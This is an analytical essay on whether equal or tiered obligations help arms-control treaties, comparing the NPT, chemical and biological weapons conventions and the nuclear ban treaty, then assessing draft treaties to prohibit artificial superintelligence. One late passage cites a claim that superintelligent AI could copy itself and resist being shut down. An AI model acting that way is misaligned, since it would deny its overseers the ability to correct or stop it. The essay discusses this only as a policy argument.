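A state can legally bind itself without any other state's agreement by making a public declaration, if it clearly intends to be bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The nuclear-armed states could make their testing moratoria legally binding in the same way, but they would lose the freedom to answer a rival's test with one of their own, which the United States and Russia have both been careful to keep.

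## Do equal obligations bring wider membership and better compliance?

Equal obligations might make governments more likely to accept an arms-control treaty's rules as fair, to join it, and to comply once they are members. These effects don't always occur together. A government that resents a treaty may still join because a powerful ally insists, and then obey for fear of getting caught. Another may praise a treaty's fairness while secretly violating it.

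Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although many members resent it. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

### Does resentment weaken the NPT?

Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), argues that fairness brings wider membership and better compliance. She defines justice as an equitable sharing of benefits and burdens, and fairness as treating like cases alike. Neither requires identical duties. States can accept an unequal rule if there is a principled reason for it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal rules were justified on the grounds that the nuclear-weapon states would eventually disarm. Many non-nuclear-weapon states now believe that the treaty only manages the existing arsenals for the benefit of their owners.

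Some conservative critics reply that governments decide whether to build the bomb for security reasons, and that complaints about unfairness are an excuse. Christopher Ford, a former American official, observes in New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* that people discuss unequal access to nuclear weapons in moral terms, which they have not usually done with other technologies. Tannenwald answers that states that don't want a bomb make the same complaints, so the complaints cannot all be excuses. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, adds in the *Hiroshima Report* (2013) that research in half a dozen disciplines, from brain science to experimental economics, has found that people care about justice. This makes the grievance more believable, though governments may not behave like individuals in experiments.

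Tannenwald's best evidence is that non-nuclear-weapon states have resisted additions to their existing duties, including stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel production. At a preparatory meeting in 2013, a Brazilian delegate said that parties should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Egypt walked out of the same meeting because a promised conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place. Egypt had helped to make the NPT permanent in 1995, partly in return for a resolution on that goal.

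Tannenwald accepts that security and economic interests also play a part. South Korea called it unfair that the United States let Japan enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel while wanting South Korea to abstain, but South Korea also hoped to become a nuclear exporter. Such mixed motives make it hard to say how much cooperation the NPT has lost through resentment alone. The loss has mostly come from parties refusing to do more, since only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

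### The 2026 review conference

At the failed NPT review conference of May 2026, the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final document to the parties for adoption. Geo News reported that negotiators had already removed much of its substance:

- a statement that Iran was not complying with its obligations;
- concern about North Korea's nuclear programme;
- a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

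Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, which would fit Tannenwald's account. But Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) says that the conference deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional issue. The 2015 dispute was about the Middle East zone and therefore partly about Israel's position outside the treaty. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. If Goodman is right, the treaty's two classes of member probably did not cause the failures of 2022 and 2026.

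The CWC imposes equal duties, but its review conferences in 2018 and 2023 also ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of disputes over Syria and Russia. A failed conference does not change any legal duties under either treaty, but it may be a sign that the treaty is losing support. Six months after the NPT conference, Khotcholava (2026), writing for UNIDIR, still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

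### Inequality outside the treaty text

Comparing treaties by their wording can hide inequality elsewhere. Fehl (2013), in *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, distinguishes three forms of inequality. In a hierarchy, members of the same institution have different rights, as in the NPT. An exclusive institution keeps some states out, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does in coordinating export controls. An informal arrangement avoids binding rules, which usually leaves powerful states more freedom.

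Fehl traces arms control since 1945 and finds no recent trend towards deeper inequality. Instead, different forms of inequality have replaced or supplemented one another. She argues that this happened because governments tried to adapt to changes in power and moral ideas but had to build on older institutions.

Some people celebrated the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines as a victory over the great powers, because its supporters concluded it despite American objections. Fehl points out that they did so by excluding likely spoilers, which made the negotiations less equal than earlier talks on conventional weapons. The CWC also imposes equal duties on its members, but some of them face the Australia Group's export controls. Governments that resent those controls may not see the convention as equal, so its record is an imperfect test of the effects of equal obligations.

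### Collusion between the superpowers

The NPT's wide membership may be due more to power than to fairness. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common explanations of the treaty. It is described either as a grand bargain that most states accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel through which the United States and the Soviet Union stopped everyone else from getting the bomb.

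Using a mathematical model of states' choices, Coe and Vaynman argue that the two explanations depend on each other. Some states wanted nuclear weapons whatever their neighbours did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. Coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers had enough only because most states complied voluntarily. The superpowers also had to act together, to share the burden and to stop either from gaining at the other's expense. Enforcement in turn made restraint safer for the willing majority, because a state that gave up nuclear weapons could expect the superpowers to restrain its neighbours.

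Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded because each had trouble with a newly nuclear ally, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. They tested the theory on records of how the superpowers reacted when states didn't join the NPT or didn't comply with it, and found support for its predictions. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

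Reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) mostly found this persuasive, but the historian Leopoldo Nuti disagreed with the explanation of why the superpowers began to cooperate. He thought the Soviet government worried mainly about West Germany, and that both sides wanted stability once each could destroy the other. Enforcement could still have worked if he is right about these motives.

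If Coe and Vaynman are right, a tiered treaty can attract nearly every state without convincing them it is fair, but it then depends on the powerful states continuing to cooperate. Julia Macdonald asked in the same forum whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in enforcement. The Quincy Institute's policy brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is now eroding the system. Dalton (2026) calls past efforts against proliferation "remarkably effective", but reports that some people in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the benefits of allies having nuclear weapons.

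### Four membership and compliance records

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans every party from developing, producing or possessing biological weapons. The table compares it with the NPT, the CWC and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW).

| Treaty | Main duties | Parties | Important states outside | Known compliance problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Tiered | 191, including North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan | IAEA governors found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of safeguards |
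| CWC | Equal | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Syria kept and used weapons; several parties destroyed theirs late |
| BWC | Equal | 189 in 2025 | Egypt, Israel | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| TPNW | Equal | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None known |

The NPT has two more parties than the BWC and two fewer than the CWC, so the totals provide little evidence that equal obligations bring in more states. For the NPT and the TPNW, which states are missing matters more than the total.

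Compliance is even harder to compare. The six states that the IAEA's governors found in breach make up about 3 percent of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, but inspectors can find only certain kinds of violation. Tannenwald points out that no institution monitors disarmament as the IAEA monitors the rest of the treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore have few precise duties to break, so the overall record looks better than critics think it should.

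States also join equal treaties for reasons that have little to do with equality. Zanders and French suggest that, for many developing countries with few military rivals, Article XI's promises about chemical trade may be the only reason to join the CWC. For other countries the article makes no difference.

### The states outside the chemical ban

Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not joined the CWC, although it offers them the same terms as every other state. South Sudan has not joined either, but nobody considers it an important holder of chemical weapons.

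Egypt's position is the hardest to explain if equally worded treaties attract more members. Egypt ratified the unequal NPT in 1981 but has never signed the CWC, and says it will not join while Israel remains outside the NPT. It is therefore staying out of the CWC to press for equality under the NPT, but after more than thirty years this has not brought Israel into the NPT.

Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but has not ratified it, citing the chemical threat from its neighbours. Destroying Syria's remaining stockpile would weaken that reason but not remove it, because Egypt would still be outside the convention. North Korea is not a party to the CWC and says it is no longer a party to the NPT. South Korea has long estimated that North Korea holds thousands of tonnes of chemical agents.

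For Egypt and Israel, a rival's weapons seem to matter more than the treaty's wording. Tobias Risse similarly finds, in research summarised by the Peace Research Center Prague, that states other than the major powers are less likely to support arms control when they have a stronger rival. An equal treaty may reassure such a state if the rival joins too, but it cannot make the rival join.

### Soviet cheating under the Biological Weapons Convention

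The Soviet Union looked after the BWC's official documents with the United States and Britain, and had accepted the same duties as they had. But it expanded its biological weapons programme in the 1970s, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, that the military was responsible.

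The convention's equal terms did not prevent this, even though they left the Soviet government no grievance to justify it. The convention also had no inspectors to detect it. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) calls the convention "fundamentally flawed" because of compromises that the great powers made for their own security.

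In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the BWC. US officials said inspectors would expose American secrets without catching cheats. The convention still has no inspectorate, so the small number of proven violations does not show that its members comply.

The CWC has inspectors, and Syria still cheated. But the inspectors could compare Syria's declaration with what they found and keep asking about the gaps, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Equal duties could plausibly make intrusive inspection easier to accept, because every government knows that its rivals face the same procedure. However, the BWC's members have had equal duties for fifty years without agreeing to inspections.

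### The equal nuclear ban

The TPNW requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its arsenal under a plan with a deadline, which is the kind of treatment critics of the NPT have asked for. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the 2017 negotiations, and none has joined since. Nearly all the countries that rely on American nuclear protection have also stayed out.

Equal obligations have not brought in even all the non-nuclear states that supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the text, but only 75 have become parties. The treaty's perfect compliance record is also weak evidence that equal obligations make states more likely to comply, since its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Two of them, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their territory but had given them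 up by the mid-1990s.

Supporters hope that the treaty will make nuclear weapons disreputable over time, as happened with poison gas, and so influence even countries that never join. Nine years is a short time to judge it by, since France and China took 24 years to join the NPT. But they could join the NPT without giving up any nuclear weapons, and the TPNW would require them to eliminate their arsenals.

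### India's decisions

India is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because one government faced treaties of different designs. It refused the NPT, rejected the test-ban treaty and stayed away from the TPNW negotiations. But it ratified the BWC in July 1974, two months after its first nuclear explosion, and the CWC in September 1996, a week before it voted against the test ban at the General Assembly. It then declared and destroyed a stockpile of mustard agent.

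Indian governments explain this as a matter of principle. They call the NPT discriminatory and, according to Tannenwald, say that India will sign only if the nuclear-weapon states accept a firm commitment and timetable for eliminating their arsenals. They praise the CWC as a nondiscriminatory treaty that abolishes a whole class of weapons.

The table shows what three explanations would lead us to expect.

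| | NPT | Test-ban treaty | CWC | TPNW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's choice | Refused | Refused | Joined | Refused |
| India wants identical wording | Refuse | Join | Join | Join |
| India wants states to end up in equal positions | Refuse | Refuse | Join | Join if its rivals do |
| India gives up only weapons it values little | Refuse | Refuse | Join | Refuse |

Formal equality alone cannot explain which treaties India joins, because the test-ban treaty's main duties are the same for everyone and India still refused to join. A wish for substantive equality explains India's choices better. It can also explain why India has stayed out of the TPNW, since India would end up weaker than China and Pakistan if it disarmed and they did not.

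But India ratified the CWC before China, the United States and Russia, and more than a year before Pakistan, which followed in October 1997. India had therefore admitted to its stockpile before Pakistan was legally bound to have none. It could expect the others to follow, since all had signed in 1993, and it could have withdrawn if they had not. Even so, it took the risk of being bound before its rivals, which it has never been willing to do with nuclear weapons.

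The likely reason is that India did not need its chemical weapons. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly promised never to develop, produce or use them. India also kept its stockpile secret until 1997, so the weapons could not deter an enemy who did not know about them. Nuclear weapons were more useful to India against China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. Dalton notes that India's nuclear ambitions mostly predated the international rules against proliferation, so resentment of those rules cannot have caused them.

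India's later conduct also suggests that it objected partly to its own place in the nuclear order. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, but it could keep its weapons and make more. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded largely in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its rules in 2008. Tannenwald writes that Indian leaders saw the deal as correcting an old injustice.

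Pakistan asked for the same exemption as India and did not get it. It then blocked talks on a treaty to stop production of material for nuclear weapons, complaining that the exemption was discriminatory. India had accepted the kind of privilege it used to condemn, although the five nuclear-weapon states had not met India's condition on disarmament. A government that gets better terms for itself may lose interest in equal terms for everyone.

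India's commitment to equal obligations can still be sincere. India has never given up a weapon under a treaty that let others keep theirs, and it would have had a strong argument against a chemical convention that let the superpowers hold a reserve. Equal terms may therefore have been necessary for India to give up its chemical weapons, but the weapons' low value was probably necessary too.

### The selection problem

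Governments have agreed equal bans mainly on weapons that the strongest states valued little. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the BWC opened for signature, and American and Soviet leaders had lost most of their interest in chemical weapons before they accepted the CWC. The five nuclear-weapon states valued their nuclear arsenals much more.

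Powerful states also influence what an equal ban covers. According to *Changing history*, a study of arms-control negotiations, militarily strong sceptics in talks after the landmine ban could accept a proposed prohibition if their technology let them work around it. Otherwise, they used their influence to weaken the agreement. The earlier test ban fits this pattern, since the United States accepted zero yield while building up a laboratory programme to replace explosive tests.

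A simple comparison between the CWC and the NPT is misleading because the weapons differ as well as the obligations. Members may comply with the CWC because its duties are equal, or because few of them want chemical weapons. The NPT's troubles may likewise come from its separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states, or from the difficulty of controlling a weapon that many governments think could save them from defeat. The NPT attracted 191 states despite that difficulty, and an equal treaty might have done worse. But it attracted them partly by requiring little of the five nuclear-weapon states, which had the most to give up.

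Comparing the NPT with the TPNW avoids part of the problem because both concern nuclear weapons. The NPT, which allows five members to keep nuclear weapons for now, includes all five, while the TPNW bans the weapons for every member and has no nuclear-armed members. But the TPNW came almost fifty years later, when most states had already renounced the bomb and had less to gain from promising again. The nuclear-armed states could also stay out without losing the NPT's restrictions on other states. In 1968 a demand for equal duties might have produced a stronger treaty or none at all. Nobody has tested an equal ban whose most powerful members still wanted to keep the weapon.

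## What would proposed AI prohibitions ask of each state?

No treaty yet prohibits artificial superintelligence (ASI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their agreement would postpone ASI, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it and call their numerical limits guesses.

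### The same ban for every party

Article I forbids every party to develop or deploy ASI, or to try to, and obliges it to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Unlike the NPT, the draft has no separate article for states that are already ahead. Article II defines ASI as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the working rules limit computing instead. They apply to training, the process that sets an AI model's internal parameters, and count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are steps of arithmetic:

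- No party may conduct or permit training above 10^24 FLOP.
- A party must report training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and obtain approval for it.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computing can achieve. The agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, could permit larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

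The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is meant to produce ASI. Unlike under the CWC, a peaceful purpose would not excuse such a run unless the technical staff had approved an exemption. This makes violations easier to prove. It also means that a state training its first large model would face the same limit as one that had already trained dozens.

### What each state could keep

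The agreement would be a freeze, so a state without a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP could not build one. By mid-2025, companies and laboratories had trained between 50 and 100 such models. The owners could keep running these models and train each one further with up to 10^23 additional FLOP.

Some of the models are open to everyone because their developers have published the parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that the use of these models can no longer be prevented, so latecomers would have some models to use. But the most valuable models are often private, and Article XIII gives parties no right to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees.

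Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. The agreement would stop the United States from extending its lead. But American companies would keep their models, and no other country could lawfully train a new one on the same scale, so much of the existing lead could last as long as the freeze.

An older draft, Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have treated existing models as the CWC treats chemical weapons. It would have required every party to prohibit the development, "possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, by civilians and armed forces alike. If it had taken effect in mid-2025, the owners of all those 50 to 100 models would have had to give them up, and the United States would probably have lost the most.

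Miotti's draft contains no timetable for deleting models and no procedure for verifying their deletion. Such a procedure would be hard to design. Inspectors can watch a furnace destroy nerve agent, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy elsewhere. A ban that required every state to delete its models might therefore leave them only in the hands of states that cheated.

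Miotti named the NPT as a source too, and its influence shows in the weaker clauses. Parties would promise to negotiate in good faith on an agency to verify the treaty and on ending an AI arms race. Governments might have waited a long time for a result, as with the NPT's similar promise on disarmament.

### Chips, factories and research

Training large models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than code. Article V of the 2025 draft therefore requires each party to place every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Parties would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and move them where necessary. Private owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Large data centres would need monitoring equipment,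 and small clusters would have to move into shared sites.

Limiting unmonitored clusters to sixteen H100s would make prohibited training slow. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, and two years to perform 10^24, the prohibited level.

Parties could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. But a sale of the machines that make the chips, even between two parties, would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Those two governments would therefore decide where new chip industries could grow. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or later leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip lasts only a few years, whereas a factory could supply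 a weapons-like AI programme long after its owner had withdrawn.

The draft restricts some research as well:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI;
- ways of spreading training over many unmonitored sites;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for more powerful or efficient AI chips.

The technical staff would ban some AI research and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the other limits would fail without these restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and somebody with sixteen unmonitored H100s could train it in a week.

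Every party would have the same duties to restrict AI research, but most would have few researchers to supervise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Countries with large AI industries would have to stop more research, while those hoping to build such an industry would lose one of the main ways to catch up.

### Whose inspectors would check

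The approval rules distinguish between the parties much more openly than the ban does. Article IV would require inspectors representing the United States and China to be on site for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and to approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. They would see the code, have supervised access to the data and check that the developers used only methods on an approved list. An Indian company would need the consent of two foreign governments, while an American company would need consent from its own government and China's.

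The two leading states would also interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in organisations that might do forbidden work. They would receive everything the technical staff learned, unfiltered, for use in their own verification. Scher and colleagues propose these arrangements because they expect that neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on an international agency alone to detect cheating by the other.

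Inspections would cover American and Chinese data centres, and the largest would probably receive the most attention. But Article VII allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. Any party could benefit from this clause, though states with large military and intelligence computing systems have the most to protect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might suffer if others thought such differences unfair.

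The favoured states would bear more of the cost. Only council members would contribute to the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it. Other parties would still pay their own domestic costs for moving chips and supervising research.

### Who would make decisions

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of the technical staff. Its decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto the staff's proposed changes to the thresholds or other technical rules. In an emergency, the head of the staff could change some limits immediately, but only for thirty days. The council could invite other parties to take part in some discussions.

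The same rule covers challenge inspections. Any party could ask for one, but it would go ahead only if the whole council agreed. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas the CWC gives a suspected state no vote on its own inspection. A party outside the AI council could not block an inspection and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The council could also amend the agreement by itself. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their recommendations. Even the NPT is less one-sided on this point, because all its parties have a vote on amendments.

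Scher and colleagues defend the small council on practical grounds. They argue that the United States and China lead AI development, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can respond quickly to new technology. Other powerful states could bargain for seats before joining. But after the agreement took effect, adding a seat would apparently require an amendment, which either founding member could block.

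A ban on ASI does not require this arrangement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the danger of ASI, has nearly the same limits on training, chips and research. But all its parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. A council of fifteen would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and none of them would have a veto. A full council could send inspectors to any party, including a permanent member, with eight votes. Every party would have to accept an amendment, which would protect small states but make the text very hard to change.

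Under this version, an international agency would supervise training runs. A run would count as approved if the agency neither ruled on it nor asked for more time within thirty days. All parties would pay according to a scale based on the UN's. The five permanent seats would still be a privilege, but a much smaller one than an American or Chinese veto over everything.

### Starting, leaving and staying out

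The 2025 draft refers to its entry into force but sets no condition for it. Scher and colleagues imagine that the United States and China would begin with declarations and exchanges of information, then negotiate limits and bring in other countries. In practice, either could prevent the agreement from starting, but no third country could block it as India, Egypt or North Korea can block the test ban. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty would have taken effect sixty days after any two states ratified it, even if neither was a leading AI power.

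Any party could leave the proposed 2025 agreement on twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to disable its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines or send them to a place the council approved. Unlike a nuclear-weapon state leaving the NPT, it would therefore lose the equipment that made leaving worthwhile. The United States and China would have the most equipment to surrender and would also be the hardest to compel.

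A country that never joined would struggle to buy AI chips, because parties would normally refuse to sell to it. Parties would also need permission to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, which are common in ordinary electronics. It could still rent monitored computing over the internet, unless the parties later forbade that. The CWC also restricts chemical trade with outsiders, but far less severely.

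Article XII would also allow any party to sabotage, seize or bomb AI equipment in another state, even one that hasn't joined, to stop it from developing ASI. These "protective actions" must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. They may not be used to justify taking territory or overthrowing a government. The council would review them afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to treat justified ones as aggression. That promise would not bind an attacked state that had never joined. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether it permits force before an attack is imminent. Every party would have the same right to act, but few would be able to bomb a distant data centre.

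Miotti's more recent proposal, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also combines a universal rule with a special role for the United States and its allies. He calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while other AI development continues for science, defence and business. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that nobody could control and that could outcompete humanity. This ban would allow far more ordinary AI than his 2023 compute cap, but governments would have to agree on how to recognise a dangerous system before it existed.

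Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements and to work with its allies to prevent and deter the development of superintelligent AI everywhere. His non-profit organisation, ControlAI, has given members of Congress a draft American law. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". In his articles, Miotti argues for a policy but does not provide treaty text, so the fairness of a prohibition would depend on terms that governments have yet to write.

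### An openly tiered alternative

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. It divided other countries into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips with few restrictions.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none.
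- Most others, including India and Kenya, had a limit equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, although approved companies could import more.

The rule formally treated countries in the middle group equally, so India had the same basic limit as Kenya despite having more than twenty times as many people. Poland was also in that group, although it belongs to NATO. Other countries had no vote on the groups and could not move up simply by meeting an agreed standard. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

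The 2025 draft agreement would treat countries differently according to whether they had joined, which each could choose to do. It sets no national limit on chips, although the council could cap world production. India might therefore own more chips under the agreement than under the American export rule, but it could do less with them. On the draft's assumptions, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, and the agreement would then require the training run to stop. The export rule set no such limit on what India could train.

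The table scores the four designs on the five points used earlier for the nuclear and chemical treaties.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti's 2023 draft | US export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Equal ban and thresholds | Equal ban and thresholds | Equal ban and thresholds | Unequal: three groups |
| What states may keep | Unequal: existing large models stay | Unequal: existing large models stay | Equal: nobody keeps large models | Unequal: no cap on the United States |
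| Verification, cost and technology | Unequal: two states approve runs, but they also fund the budget | Mostly equal: one agency, shared costs | Undecided: agency left to later talks | Unequal: access depends on group |
| Say in decisions | Unequal: two vetoes | Mostly equal: five permanent seats, no vetoes | Undecided: yearly conference, no voting rule | Unequal: United States alone |
| Entry into force | Not set; needs both leaders in practice | Not set | Equal: any two states | Unequal: United States alone |

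Miotti's 2023 draft scores well partly because it leaves the hardest questions open. Comparing the first two columns is more useful because both versions contain detailed rules. The two versions prohibit much the same things but differ greatly in who would apply the prohibitions.

### The United States, India and Kenya

Suppose that all three countries joined the 2025 agreement in its original form, with only the United States and China on the council.

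| | United States | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Training above 10^24 FLOP, which its leading companies already do | Any plan to train above 10^24 FLOP | The same, if it has any such plans |
| Keep | Existing models, data centres and chip companies | Existing models and chips | Existing models and chips |
| Open to inspection | Large data centres and AI laboratories, with China as the main outside inspector | Clusters above sixteen H100s, to American and Chinese inspectors | The same |
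| Decide | Veto over rules, inspections and amendments | No vote | No vote |

The United States would give up more current activity than any other state. Its companies would have to stop building larger models. They would also have to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres, which no American government has ever accepted. In return, the United States would keep its existing models and could block any later change it opposed.

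India would give up fewer of its current activities but more of its possible future ones. An Indian company could run open models and train new ones up to 10^24 FLOP, if both inspectors agreed. China could stop India from importing machines for an advanced chip factory, even if the United States approved. India could request an inspection of a suspected secret American project, but the United States could block it. If the United States suspected India, it would need only China's agreement for an inspection. India might have enough influence to demand a council seat as a condition of joining.

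Suppose a university in Nairobi, Kenya, had 24 H100s, worth about 750,000 dollars at 2025 prices, and wanted to train a Swahili model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The training run would use a twentieth of the prohibited amount of compute and take about 24 days. The university would first have to declare the cluster and probably move it to a monitored site. It would then have to send its code to the technical staff, give them access to its data and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to arrive and sign. Splitting the chips into two smaller clusters to avoid registration would break Article V, and the training would still need approval because of its size.

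A model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, and the university could train it in about a week on sixteen unregistered chips. Kenya would pay nothing towards the regular budget and could buy more chips with little difficulty. If it stayed out of the agreement, it would be legally free to train any model but would struggle to buy the chips.

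## Would a universal AI prohibition escape the objections to tiering?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has two classes of member because five states had already exploded nuclear devices when governments wrote it. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet built artificial superintelligence (ASI), so governments could still ban it without letting any country keep it. The Trump administration confuses matters by calling all AI "super intelligence". When President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), he was talking about the AI that exists now.

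### The case for an equal ban

If a treaty took effect before anyone had ASI, no country could lawfully have it. The American government would have no more right to build it than the Kenyan government, and no cut-off date would separate the countries that had it from the rest. This argument holds only until someone builds ASI, and on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If a company built a controllable ASI before the treaty took effect, its government would probably demand to keep it, and negotiators would face the same problem as those who negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

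The leading countries would also have to stop the most work. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such an agreement might end, Finke (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Companies in both countries would have to give up their next generation of models, while a country with no such companies would not have to stop any current work.

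The American government still values this lead highly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By contrast, the United States had lost most of its interest in chemical weapons before it renounced them. An AI ban would therefore require the strongest states to give up more than the chemical ban did, which makes it fairer but harder to negotiate.

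Supporters also argue that the danger is the same for everyone. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. A state controls its nuclear weapons, whereas ASI could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If Browne is right, a ban takes nothing useful from anyone, because even the country that built ASI would not control it.

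Governments may not share that belief. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, accepts that a reckless government might build ASI if it expected a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but says the real odds are far worse. A government that trusts its own laboratories to control ASI would see the ban as a sacrifice, while one that expects a rival to succeed would see it as protection. Both might sign, but they could later disagree about whether they still needed the ban.

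### What the leaders would keep

A ban on ASI would leave the leading countries with their trained models, chips and experts, much as the test-ban treaty let states that had finished testing keep their warheads and data. India has long argued that AI governance must not become a way of "freezing the capability gap", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

A limit on the computing used in training might even widen the gap. Finke points out that under such a limit, better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained with the same amount of computing. Countries with the most data and researchers would probably improve theirs fastest. Negotiators could restrict research too, as the 2025 draft agreement does, but that would also hold back latecomers.

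The size of the lead a treaty preserved would also depend on what it froze. The gap between American and Chinese models is seven months. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He is not a neutral judge, but American export controls have aimed to keep China behind. A freeze on new chip factories could lock in a gap that those controls helped to create, so China would have more reason to object to it than to a freeze on new models.

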